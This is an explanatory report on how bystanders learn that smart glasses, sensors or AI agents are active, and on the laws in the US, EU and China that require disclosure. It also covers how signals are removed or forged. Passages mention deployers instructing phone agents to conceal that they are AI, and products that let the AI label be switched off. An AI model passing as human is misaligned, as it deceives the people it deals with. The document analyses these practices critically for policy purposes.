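# How bystanders can learn that an AI agent or sensor is active, and how hard the signal is to remove

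## Bystanders, disclosure signals and what counts as tampering

A disclosure signal is anything that lets people, or the devices they carry, detect that an AI system or a sensor is active. Examples include the small light that comes on when camera glasses record, a spoken notice at the start of a phone call that the caller is an AI, a radio message that a security camera broadcasts to nearby phones, and a hidden pattern in machine-written text. These signals are mainly for bystanders, the people affected by an AI system or sensor they did not choose to use. Some statutes now require such signals, and engineers have designed others that no law requires. A signal's usefulness depends on whether it reaches the bystander and how easily someone can remove it while keeping the system working.

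Smart glasses look like ordinary spectacles but contain a camera, microphones and speakers, and often a link to an AI assistant. In an interview in CIVICUS Lens' *PRIVACY RIGHTS* (2026), Tom Sulston of the Australian group Digital Rights Watch contrasted them with phones. People who film with a phone do so in plain view, so the person being filmed can object, leave or behave differently, whereas someone facing smart glasses sees only the wearer's face and the frames. CBS News, in *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses raises privacy and consent* (August 2026), reported that a man wearing Meta's glasses had secretly filmed Toluwa Omitowoju. She found out when friends, and people she had not talked to in years, sent her the video, which she estimated had more than 200,000 views.

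Even a bystander who recognises the glasses knows little about what they are doing. The camera may be off, taking a single photograph, streaming live, or sending an image to an AI assistant that describes the scene to the wearer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, notes in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that the microphones may pick up a conversation the wearer is not part of. In its press release, the EDPB says bystanders may not know that someone is processing data about them, who is doing it, or why.

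A receptionist at a dental practice answers the phone, and a fluent voice asks to move an appointment. She has only the number on the display and the caller's words to go on. If the caller is an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying, posting or phoning, with little step-by-step direction), a smooth conversation may not reveal this. She also cannot tell which company built the agent, who set it to work, or whether it keeps a transcript. Unlike a person in front of camera glasses, however, she can ask the caller whether it is an AI. A model's own statement that it is an AI is called a self-disclosure, and this signal is only as reliable as the model's disposition to answer truthfully.

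### Users, bystanders, providers and deployers

The user is the person who gives the system its instructions, such as the patient who told the agent to move the appointment or the wearer of the glasses. The provider is the company that develops the AI system or device and puts it on the market. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to use. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) makes similar distinctions, but calls the provider a developer and defines the deployer as whoever operates the system and serves it to users. It gives the example of Microsoft, which builds OpenAI's models into its own products but did not develop them.

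One person can hold several of these roles. Someone who wears their own smart glasses is both user and deployer, but if a shop equips its staff with them, the shop is the deployer and the staff are the users. By contrast, a bystander such as the receptionist has no account with the agent's provider, has accepted no terms and has no settings menu, so she learns only what somebody else decides to tell her.

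Each party could therefore leave it to another to inform bystanders. For glasses, the EDPB says that a manufacturer or AI service that decides why and how to process personal data cannot rely on wearers to meet its own duty to inform people. This matters in practice because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not bind a wearer who acts for purely personal or household purposes, so the wearer may have no duty under it to inform anyone.

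### The five links a signal must complete

A disclosure signal works only if the system emits it, it reaches the bystander, and the bystander notices and understands it. The absence of the signal must also indicate that the system is inactive. Otherwise, a bystander who sees no light can't tell whether the system is on.

A device can be designed to give no signal during some uses. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hamburg took apart a pair of first-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses and published the results in September 2026. According to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026), the investigators also found that the indicator light on second-generation glasses comes on for photographs and video but stays off when the wearer only talks to the AI assistant about the surroundings. The French regulator, CNIL, notes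 in *Smart glasses* that certain uses have no indicator at all.

Carriage is how the signal gets from the system to the person. The Hamburg investigators found the light essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, and useful only to people who stand close and look straight at the frame. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, makes the same complaint about viewing angle and lighting in *Smart glasses*. Online, the signal is similarly lost when a website converts an uploaded picture to another format and discards the note identifying it as AI-made.

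Two German authorities disagree about whether the light on smart glasses makes recording recognisable. *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that the Federal Network Agency saw no basis for a ban because the light does so, while Hamburg's commissioner came to the opposite result. *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* (Reuter, 2026) quotes the commissioner as saying that the light is perceptible only to a limited extent. Part of the dispute may be over whether it is enough that an attentive person can see the light, or whether people who are busy, for example paying for coffee, must also notice it. On whether people notice, *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR* (Rijo, 2026) reports the EDPB's view that current indicators leave many bystanders unaware.

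Understanding fails when a bystander sees the signal but draws the wrong conclusion. *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, stresses that an active camera is not always recording, since a device may process an image without storing it. Bitkom's members have an interest in that distinction, but it is a real one. Because a single light doesn't show how an image is being used, a bystander may think the glasses are filming when they are only translating a street sign. Or they may ignore what looks like a holiday photo, unaware that it is being sent to an AI company.

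Invented numbers can illustrate the fifth link. Suppose 100 people wearing smart glasses pass by and 10 of them are filming. Without looking for a light, a passer-by would put the chance that any one wearer is filming at 10%. If the passer-by can see the light on nine of the ten who are filming, 91 wearers show no visible light and one of them is filming, a chance of about 1%. Seeing no light is then reassuring. If the passer-by can see the light on only two of the ten, 98 wearers show no visible light and eight of them are filming, a chance of about 8%. The passer-by then learns almost nothing from seeing no light. Every weakness earlier in the chain therefore weakens the last link too. Even a signal with an independent 90% chance of getting through each of the first four links gets through all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

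### Tampering, and who might do it

Tampering means removing, hiding, forging or altering a disclosure signal while the system keeps working. Switching a camera off also stops its signal, but this is not tampering because there is no longer anything to disclose. Sunlight that drowns out a light is not tampering either, nor is a design in which the light never comes on for AI queries, although both leave the bystander equally uninformed. The definition includes forging because people have no reason to believe a real signal if devices or other people can fake it at will.

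The most obvious tamperer is the person holding the device, who can work on it in private for as long as they like. A deployer often needs no technical skill. For example, the company that runs a phone agent may be able to instruct it not to mention that it is an AI. A remote attacker has neither the device nor the right to configure it, and must take over its software, perhaps without the owner knowing. A platform between sender and recipient can also remove a label, perhaps unintentionally, since software that compresses images can discard the label along with other data it does not need.

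These parties act at different points and with different powers, so a defence usually stops only some of them. For example, making a light physically hard to block doesn't stop a hacker from switching it off in software, and someone can still put tape over a light whose software is protected.

*Caveat (IoT) Emptor* (Jakkamsetti, Kim and Tsudik, 2023) describes PAISA, a research design that makes cameras, thermostats and other connected devices announce themselves to nearby phones. The announcements continue even if an attacker has taken over all of the device's ordinary software. PAISA is not meant to withstand a physical attack on the device or local jamming of the radio signal, and it does not cover home-made devices or those from manufacturers that never adopted it. A guest in a rented flat would therefore have good protection against a stranger who hacks the host's camera, but much less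 against a host who set out to hide one.

### The building blocks

The simplest signal is a recording light, which shows that a device's camera is capturing. An interlock prevents the sensor from running unless the signal is on, just as a microwave oven will not heat with its door open. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Meta says its glasses have a safeguard of this kind, which stops the camera from working if someone tries to cover the light. Hamburg's investigators found weaknesses in that safeguard.

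A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip, isolated by hardware, whose code keeps running correctly even if the rest of the device's software is compromised. PAISA uses a widely available one, ARM's TrustZone, which divides a small processor into a secure region and a normal one. The camera's everyday software runs in the normal region, while the code that sends the announcements runs in the secure region. The secure region also controls a timer and the network connection, so malware in the normal region cannot stop or delay the announcements.

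Regular announcements are not enough if their content has become false. Jakkamsetti and colleagues give the example of a motion detector in a rented flat that accurately announces itself as a motion detector while malware inside it reports the guest's movements to an outsider. Attestation addresses this with a signed report by which a device proves what software it is running. Usually, a verifier sends the device a fresh challenge, the device computes a check value over the challenge and the contents of its program memory, and the verifier compares the result with what the genuine software would produce. In PAISA, the secure region measures the software on the device itself, and each announcement includes the result. If the check fails, the guest's phone can detect that the description is not to be trusted. Attestation establishes which software is running but not whether that software is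 harmless, so a detector designed by its own manufacturer to report on guests would pass.

The report carries a digital signature, which is a code made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check where the report came from and whether it has been altered.

That arrangement suits bystanders because a stranger's phone can check an announcement without sharing any secret with the camera. Each PAISA announcement carries a timestamp, a description of the device's sensors and functions, and a signature over them. The timestamp guards against replayed recordings of old announcements, which would still have valid signatures. The signature doesn't show where the device is, so an attacker who relays a genuine announcement to another place can make a camera appear to be in a room that has none. Jakkamsetti and colleagues regard such relaying as nearly impossible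 to prevent.

A metadata label is a machine-readable note, attached to content or a request, that says AI produced it. An image file might have a field reading "made with AI", and an agent that visits a website might name itself in its request. Labels are easy to add and easy for software to read, but because the label is separate from the content, anyone who handles the file can delete it without changing the picture. A digital signature over the label would show whether someone had changed it, but would not restore a label deleted along with its signature. The more honest systems sign their labels, the more reason there is to be suspicious when a signature is missing.

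A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content or behaviour itself, which a detector can find. A text generator might use certain words slightly more often than usual, which a reader would not notice but a program with the list of words could detect over several paragraphs. Removing the pattern requires changing the text, so a watermark is harder to lose by accident than a label. However, a bystander needs the detector to see it. Chan and colleagues note that watermarks usually apply to text, images or sound, while agents also take actions such as buying a plane ticket through an airline's website. They therefore propose agent identifiers, a broader class of signal that covers all of an agent's outputs, including its use of outside tools and services.

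### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal texts establish who must provide a signal to whom, and sometimes what form it must take, but not whether anyone complies. Design analyses such as the PAISA paper establish what a mechanism would guarantee if its assumptions held, but those assumptions (an honest manufacturer, no physical attack) are often the problem. A security test can prove that a particular safeguard on a particular product fails, but a safeguard that passes has only been shown to withstand what the testers tried. Products also change, and the glasses that Hamburg took apart were a 2023 model.

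Surveys record what people say. In Bitkom's survey, 82% of Germans aged 16 and over considered a clearly visible marking of ongoing recording important, which is good evidence that they want the marking but not that they would notice it. Experiments can test noticing directly, though participants who know they are in a study may pay more attention than people on a street. Measurements of deployed systems give real rates, but only for the systems that researchers can find, so they probably miss agents that hide well.

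Case reports have a similar gap. Omitowoju's case shows that a person can be filmed by smart glasses without knowing it, but not how often this happens. It came to light because the video spread far enough for her friends to see it. If the man had kept it to himself, she would probably never have known there was anything to report.

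## What the laws on bots and AI agents require

The dental receptionist's legal right to know that an AI is phoning her depends on where she works. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required the company that built the agent to design it so that she finds out. California's general law on bots covers only those that communicate online, so it does not apply to an ordinary phone call. Other US states have laws about chatbots that sell things or keep people company, and China regulates the labels on AI-made content. The laws also differ widely in how they treat a person who removes the signal.

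### California's bot law

California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), which took effect on 1 July 2019, bans certain deceptive uses of bots towards people in the state. It applies to whoever uses the bot, usually the deployer. *I Am Robot*, a commentary by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes it as the first regulation of its kind in the US.

An account is a bot only if all or substantially all of its actions or posts are "not the result of a person". This definition fits an account that posts by itself all day better than it fits today's AI agents. An agent that logs in to its user's own account and sends a few messages may fall outside the definition, because a person still does most of what the account does.

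Using a bot breaks the law only if the user intends to mislead the other person about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication. Suppose a shop's chatbot calls itself Emma and correctly tells a customer that a jacket is waterproof. The customer may believe Emma is human, but the shop has told her nothing false about the jacket, so it has a good argument that it is within the law. If Emma claims to have worn the jacket through a week of rain, the shop can no longer make that argument. Proving what the shop intended is much harder than proving that a notice was missing.

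The law also applies only if the deception is meant to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election. It therefore does not cover a bot that befriends someone to collect gossip about a neighbour, even if it passes for human.

The statute's ban covers conduct "online", which means on any public-facing website or application, so using a bot to deceive a buyer on a small forum can break the law. The statute also defines an "online platform" as a site or application with at least 10 million monthly US visitors or users for most of the past year. This definition matters only for a later clause, under which the law imposes no duty on service providers of online platforms, so a large social network has no duty under the statute to look for bots.

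A person who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under SB 1001. Steptoe's *No Bots About It*, another law firm's commentary, calls this a safe harbour. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with, but the statute does not specify its wording or timing. SB 1001 does not replace other legal duties, so a person who uses a labelled bot to make false claims about a product may still break consumer law.

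The statute does not make tampering with a bot label a separate offence. A deployer that deletes its own label loses the safe harbour, but is liable only if the other elements of the offence are met. The statute names no enforcer and sets no penalty. California's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, is the obvious way to enforce it against a shop, but is less suited to a political campaign's bot.

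The California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025) would have rewritten the law and added a definition of generative AI. The Assembly passed the bill, but according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), a Senate committee held it back in August 2025.

### Companion chatbots and the right to sue

A second California law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has been in force since January 2026 and applies regardless of the operator's intent. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human, the operator must display a clear and conspicuous notice that it is not.

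The operator must tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI, whether or not anyone would be misled. By default, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. These reminders are for users who have been talking to the system for hours and may have stopped thinking about what it is.

SB 243 does little for most bystanders. It excludes bots used only for customer service or a business's operational purposes, as well as simple voice assistants on stand-alone speakers. The person listening to a companion chatbot is usually its user, who opened the app on purpose. If a friend's companion app helps write a message, the recipient doesn't see the notice on the friend's screen.

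Its enforcement clause is stronger than anything in SB 1001. Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations. If a teenager chats for seven hours and the operator sends neither of the two reminders due, a court might count one violation or two. Across many users, the difference would be large. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the law has drawn attention for the damages claims it could produce.

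New York's law on AI companions, S-3008C, also requires periodic reminders, but for users of any age, and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. Maine's broader rule bars businesses from letting a chatbot mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human unless they give clear notice. A business can break this rule without intending to deceive. In Utah, a business must disclose its AI in ordinary consumer transactions when someone clearly asks, while members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, such as those involving health or financial advice. The rule for ordinary transactions helps only people who are suspicious enough to ask, and people are less likely to suspect a chatbot that imitates a human well.

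### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the Act's only article on transparency, binds both providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets it. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 but, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), postponed formal adoption until all translations were ready. By November, the Commission's website described the guidelines as adopted.

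Under paragraph 1, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply if this is obvious, or if the law authorises the system for detecting or prosecuting crime, as with an undercover AI agent. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself as an AI.

Paragraph 2 applies to providers of systems that generate or manipulate sound, images, video or text. They must put a machine-readable mark on the output and make sure people have a way to detect it. Spell-checking and other standard editing are exempt.

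Paragraph 3 requires deployers of two kinds of system to tell everyone exposed to the system that it is operating. The first kind infers emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice. The second uses such data to sort people into categories, for example by age.

Paragraph 4 also requires deployers to disclose deep fakes, meaning AI-made images, sound or video that resemble real people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Art and satire may carry a less intrusive label.

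Paragraph 5 requires the information to be clear and distinguishable, and to reach people no later than when they first interact with the system or encounter its output. The Commission rules out notices that appear only in terms and conditions or deep in a menu. Paragraph 6 leaves other legal duties in place, and paragraph 7 provides for codes of practice.

The article has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply with paragraph 2, but got no extra time for the duty to identify chatbots and agents. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority, so the receptionist could do so without being a customer of the agent's provider.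 Unlike SB 243, the Act does not provide for a fixed sum in damages.

### Agents that deal with third parties

The AI Act never uses the word "agent". According to Conventus Law's analysis of the draft guidelines, the Commission considered adding agents to the legislation and decided against it. The guidelines still cover agents. The Commission treats an agent as an interactive system if it can deal with the person instructing it or with anyone else while carrying out a task, for example by making bookings, negotiating a contract or handling correspondence.

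A provider often can't predict whether its agent will deal with people. The same agent may compare prices on websites one morning and email a plumber the next. The Commission says that a provider that can't tell in advance whether its agent will deal directly with people should design and instruct it to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. Conventus Law sees this as a real expansion, from disclosure where interaction is certain to disclosure where it is plausible.

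The Commission expects a spoken disclosure at the start of a phone call. A distinctive tone may help people recognise the AI but is not enough alone, and neither is the word "assistant", which could describe a human. In an email, a label at the top would be enough. A hidden watermark would not satisfy paragraph 1, because the recipient cannot perceive it while reading. Providers must also ensure that the system discloses what it is when someone asks or seems confused about it.

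The guidelines would also have the agent disclose whom it is acting for. For the receptionist, this is at least as useful as knowing that the caller is an AI, since it tells her whose appointment to move and whom to call back if something goes wrong. The legal basis is weaker, however, because Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. A provider could accept that duty and still dispute the duty to disclose whom the agent is acting for.

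Another weakness of paragraph 1 is that it binds only the provider. A company that deploys a phone agent and instructs it to pass as human may have breached consumer law, but paragraph 1 places no duty on it as a deployer. According to the Commission, the provider must ensure that people stay informed throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it. A deployer that modifies a system and puts it into service under its own name can become a provider, but instructing an agent not to disclose that it is an AI may not count as such a modification. Much therefore depends on whether the law lets providers sell agents that have a switch for hiding the AI label, as some products do.

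Article 50 applies to open-source systems too. Someone who publishes only a model, not a working system, has no duty under the article, though the Commission encourages them to build in disclosure anyway. The duty falls first on whoever turns the model into a phone agent and puts the agent into service.

In the Commission's reading, the duty to inform in paragraph 1 doesn't apply when agents deal only with each other, because there is no person to inform. If the patient's agent negotiates with scheduling software at the dental practice, neither has to identify itself unless the exchange is meant to reach a person. The Commission also excludes web requests and browser actions from the marking duty in paragraph 2, though some researchers who study agent traffic dispute this reading.

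### When an AI is obvious

To rely on the exception to paragraph 1 for obvious AI, a provider must show that an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt" about what they are dealing with. The Commission distinguishes knowing that AI systems exist from recognizing one in a particular conversation. Without that distinction, any provider could avoid paragraph 1 by claiming that everyone knows chatbots are machines.

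The provider first has to identify that audience, including people it did not target but could foresee using the system, and then ask how well informed and attentive an average member would be. The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a help-desk chatbot on a public website, because people may take the chatbot's replies for a human's. The provider also cannot use the exception if children, elderly people or people with cognitive disabilities may use the system and it is less obvious to them that they are dealing with AI.

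An agent that phones strangers would almost never qualify for the EU's exception to the notice requirement, because it may reach anyone who has a telephone, and a natural voice makes it less obvious that the caller is an AI. Under EU law, the provider has to justify leaving the notice out. California's SB 243 uses a similar test, but its general duty arises only if a reasonable person would be misled, so somebody suing over a missing notice has to establish that first.

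### People whom an AI only watches

Paragraph 1 does not require disclosure to someone who is in view of a camera but never interacts with the AI that processes the picture. The Commission treats a system as interactive only if it involves a two-way exchange, and it excludes systems that only passively collect data, such as facial recognition at a door. Smart glasses that answer their wearer's questions interact with the wearer, so the duty to disclose covers the wearer, who already knows about the AI, but not bystanders.

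Paragraph 3 of Article 50 is written for bystanders. It protects everyone exposed to the system, including children, whether the analysis happens live or afterwards. In the Commission's example, a museum that photographs visitors as they enter a room and assigns them to age groups should put a visible notice at every possible entrance. The notice must state that the system is operating, but Article 50 does not require it to give the reason, which data protection law covers.

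The coverage is still narrow. The two definitions concern inferring emotions or intentions and assigning people to categories, so software that only identifies a stranger by face falls outside paragraph 3. So do private users, because the Act does not impose deployer duties on people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. A shop that analysed customers' moods through its staff's glasses would have to inform the customers, but a customer who analysed the staff's moods for private amusement would not have to inform the staff. Data protection law covers part of this gap, though it also has an exemption for household use.

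If a shop decides in June to run an age-sorting program on its May recordings, a sign at the door can't inform the customers, who have already left. A shop that wants the option of analyzing its recordings later would have to put up its notice before it starts recording.

### Marks designed to resist removal

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary document drafted by independent experts, details how to meet the marking duty in paragraph 2. It is based on the view that no single marking technique is currently good enough for most content. Signatories therefore mark images, sound, video and formatted documents with both a digitally signed metadata label and an imperceptible watermark, which serves as a backup if the label is lost.

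Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it gets only a watermark, and very short text gets no mark at all. Signatories must watermark text longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), even though the watermark may be unreliable. They may then restrict the detector to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because a weak detector could mislead the public. A bystander who receives a suspicious 300-word message may therefore be unable to check it for a watermark, even if it has one.

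Signatories to the Code must test their marks against ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping, screenshots, translation and paraphrase. They must also assess deliberate attacks, including removing a mark or copying it onto other content, which could make a genuine photograph look AI-made. The Code sets no minimum survival rate for any of these tests. Signatories must match the state of the art as far as is technically feasible. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they may rely on their own documented tests, which authorities can review. Two companies could therefore both meet the legal requirement for "robust" marks with marks of very different strength.

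By 18 November 2026 the Code had 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. For the receptionist's phone call, the Code covers only the marking of the synthetic voice. The law firm Covington points out that the Code leaves out the duties to tell people they are interacting with an AI and to inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation.

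### Who may not remove a label

Article 50 requires providers to make marks robust but has no general ban on removing them. A deployer who must label a deep fake breaches paragraph 4 by publishing it without the label. A private person who strips the metadata from an AI-made picture does not breach that paragraph, and neither does a platform that only passes on other people's content. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks but does not require them to.

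The Code fills part of the gap through contracts. Signatories must use their terms of use or documentation to prohibit people from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata labels, although for open-source systems they need only recommend against it. The prohibition does not mention watermarks. Signatories also promise not to sell or advertise tools whose purpose is to circumvent metadata labels or watermarks. According to the Code, nobody can guarantee compliance downstream. Someone who finds a picture online with its marks already removed may never have agreed to any provider's terms.

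China has gone furthest. Its central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI-made content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Article 10 forbids any organisation or individual to maliciously delete, alter, fabricate or conceal these labels, or to supply others with tools or services for doing so.

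The Measures do not define "maliciously", so a company whose software discards metadata to make files smaller could argue that it meant no harm. The Measures partly address this by requiring platforms to check uploaded files for hidden labels and add a visible notice when they find one. If the hidden label is missing but the platform detects other traces of AI generation, it must mark the file as suspected AI-generated content, so a file stripped of its metadata may still be labeled.

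A provider may also lawfully supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it and the provider first explains the user's duties and responsibilities. The provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The user must still declare the content as AI-made when publishing it online. If the user doesn't, the logs may help the authorities find out who received the unlabelled file.

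California will soon have a narrower rule under a law called AB 853. Large platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, so far as they can technically avoid it, but accidental loss would remain lawful. The legal tracker Ungovr dates the law's obligations on hosting platforms to 1 January 2027.

All these removal rules protect labels on content. None of them squarely covers a deployer who tells a phone agent to stop identifying itself.

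### Free speech and anonymity

In the US, a duty to disclose also raises a free speech question, because it compels speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed an early version of SB 1001 that would have required platforms to act on reports of suspected bots. People use bots for poetry, satire and political argument, and the group expected that human users would be mistaken for bots too. Anyone who disliked an account could report it as a bot, and a cautious platform might label or delete it.

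In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo accept that a label saying only "I am a bot" neither censors the message nor names its author, but they worry more about enforcement. A person accused of running an unlabelled bot may have to reveal who they are to prove that a human writes the posts, which could expose a dissident or a whistleblower. They also argue that disclosure laws fit their stated aims poorly, and that companies or other governments could later use the enforcement systems for censorship.

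The final text of SB 1001 meets several of these objections. It imposes no duty on platforms, so it gives them no legal reason to act on false reports. A poetry bot may pass as human unless someone uses it to sell something or influence an election by deceit. US constitutional law also gives states some room to require disclosure in commerce. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that advertisers include factual information to prevent deception. The election half of the ban is harder to defend, since the Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre* (1995).

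These replies do not resolve the worry about unmasking, since an investigator still has to find out who, or what, runs an account. Limiting the law to proven deceit means fewer people will face such an inquiry, but it also leaves many undisclosed bots outside the law, which a bystander may not think worthwhile. SB 243, Maine and the EU made the opposite choice and do not require intent to deceive, although SB 243 applies only to companionship and Maine's law only to commerce, where the free speech objection is weaker.

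Anonymity matters more when the signal identifies a person. Under the EU guidelines, an agent is asked to disclose whom it acts for. This is reasonable when the agent is booking a dentist appointment, but harder to defend when a tenant uses one to ask a housing authority, anonymously, about a landlord's duties. For content, by contrast, the Commission states that providers should not process information about the creator for marking and detection. China gives more weight to tracing. Its hidden labels carry the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, an official of the country's internet regulator presents labelling as a way to establish who generated content and where it came from.

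### The enforcement record

SB 1001 has been in force for more than seven years without a widely reported penalty or judgment. Article 50 has applied for only four months, and no fine under it appears to be public yet. In China, Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported that companies including DeepSeek, Douyin and Xiaohongshu had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools as the rules took effect. This is evidence that large companies changed their products, but it doesn't establish what share of AI-made uploads carries a label or how often the authorities punish people who remove one. The Measures set no penalties and refer regulators to other laws.

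An empty record is hard to interpret. Businesses might be complying, or prosecutors might have other priorities or be unable to prove intent. Complaints would probably be few even if violations were common, because a receptionist who realises that the caller is an AI has lost little from the missing notice, and people who never find out cannot complain, as with covert filming. Private suits under SB 243 may produce a fuller public record, because court filings are usually open, but they too will come only from people who found out.

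Disclosure laws do make it easier to test what AI agents do in practice. Before August 2026, an AI caller in the EU that didn't disclose that it was an AI may have broken no specific rule, so a researcher who recorded such calls would have documented a design choice. The same recordings made now could be evidence of a breach. They could also include violations that complaints miss, because the researcher would know from the start that the caller was an AI.

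## What the law requires of cameras, drones and self-driving cars

People who walk past someone else's camera in the EU depend mainly on the GDPR, which applies whenever a device processes information about an identifiable person. Article 50 of the AI Act does little for them. On 13 October 2026 the EDPB adopted a statement on how the GDPR applies to smart glasses. The statement is preliminary and, as Rijo notes, binds no company and names no manufacturer. But the authorities that make up the EDPB also investigate and fine companies, so manufacturers have reason to take it seriously.

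### Who must inform the people in view

If a woman wearing camera glasses films a street market and sends the clip to her sister, the GDPR's household exemption covers her, since the EDPB gives sharing a video only with a relative or friend as an example. If she posts the clip on a public social media account, she loses the exemption and becomes a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. She must then meet the GDPR's duties, including transparency towards the people in the clip. The same applies if she films for her job or for a political campaign.

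The wearer's legal duty is therefore a poor basis for a signal during filming. She may not decide to post the clip until a month later, when it is too late to warn the stallholders that a camera is running.

The EDPB wants authorities to interpret the household exemption narrowly and case by case. It cites *Ryneš* (2014), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a homeowner's security camera was not a purely personal matter because it also filmed the public footpath. On that reasoning, someone whose glasses film the street all day might fall outside the exemption even without sharing the footage. Employees could hardly claim the exemption for the workplace recording that Roccia describes in *A view from Brussels*. The human resources director of a Belgian supermarket chain told Roccia that employees were secretly recording internal meetings with smart glasses, then posting the recordings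 or using them as leverage.

If the woman at the market asks her glasses what a stall is selling, the company that runs the AI assistant may analyse an image with other shoppers in it. According to the EDPB, the company can be a controller for that analysis, alone or jointly with others, even if the woman is exempt. Bitkom distinguishes between processing an image and storing it. Whether the company stores the image may affect how intrusive the use is, but the GDPR applies either way.

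Such a company must not leave it to the wearer to inform people, but the usual methods work badly with strangers. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the EDPB's view that privacy notices do not seem sufficient for people who don't use the glasses. The company has no relationship with them, which also makes valid consent difficult to obtain. Consent given after the recording does not count.

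The GDPR may not require anyone to tell the people in view about a recording if the wearer is exempt and the footage never leaves the wearer's own devices. The manufacturer may not be a controller in that case, because it decides nothing about that particular recording. A rule about the design of the glasses would apply even in this case, because it wouldn't depend on what the wearer did with the footage.

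### What regulators want from the light

The EDPB recommends indicators visible in many lighting conditions, along with sounds such as a shutter click, spoken commands, phone alerts for people who opt in, and frames that look less like ordinary glasses. According to SmarterArticles, it wants these measures to be "impossible or difficult to disable", given the state of the art, and says that recording should not be possible while the indicator is covered, which is in effect a call for an interlock. The EDPB also warns that people with visual impairments may not see an LED and that others may mistake a white one for a reflection or sun glare.

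These are recommendations, but a poor signal can also weaken a company's legal case for using the footage. A company that wants to train AI on bystanders' images without their consent would normally rely on "legitimate interest", which requires it to weigh its own interest against theirs. The EDPB considers such training particularly difficult to justify when bystanders don't know they are being recorded and wouldn't expect their images to be used this way. A more noticeable light would therefore strengthen the company's case somewhat, although people who notice it may still not expect the company to train a model on their faces.

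That incentive could weaken. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that EU member states are backing changes to the GDPR that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for AI training and remove an unconditional right to object. Soares also reports that five member states, including France and Germany, want a common EU approach to the glasses, partly because they see gaps in how the rules protect bystanders. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, acknowledged that safeguards are needed but said she was confident in the existing rules.

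The data protection authorities of the G7 countries published a compendium of their positions in June 2026. According to the compendium, some authorities doubt that recording lights work and point out that nobody has tested them comprehensively in the field. It also cites a suggestion by the Berlin Group, an international working group of regulators, that very small devices should inform people by non-visual means, such as a broadcast signal. The compendium sets no common rule, and the authorities assign responsibility differently. France's CNIL asks wearers of smart glasses to tell those around them when the glasses are active and to get explicit consent before publishing images. Canada's privacy commissioner advises people to favour devices with a physical cover for the camera. A closed cover shows everyone nearby that the camera is not recording, although an open cover does not prove that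 it is.

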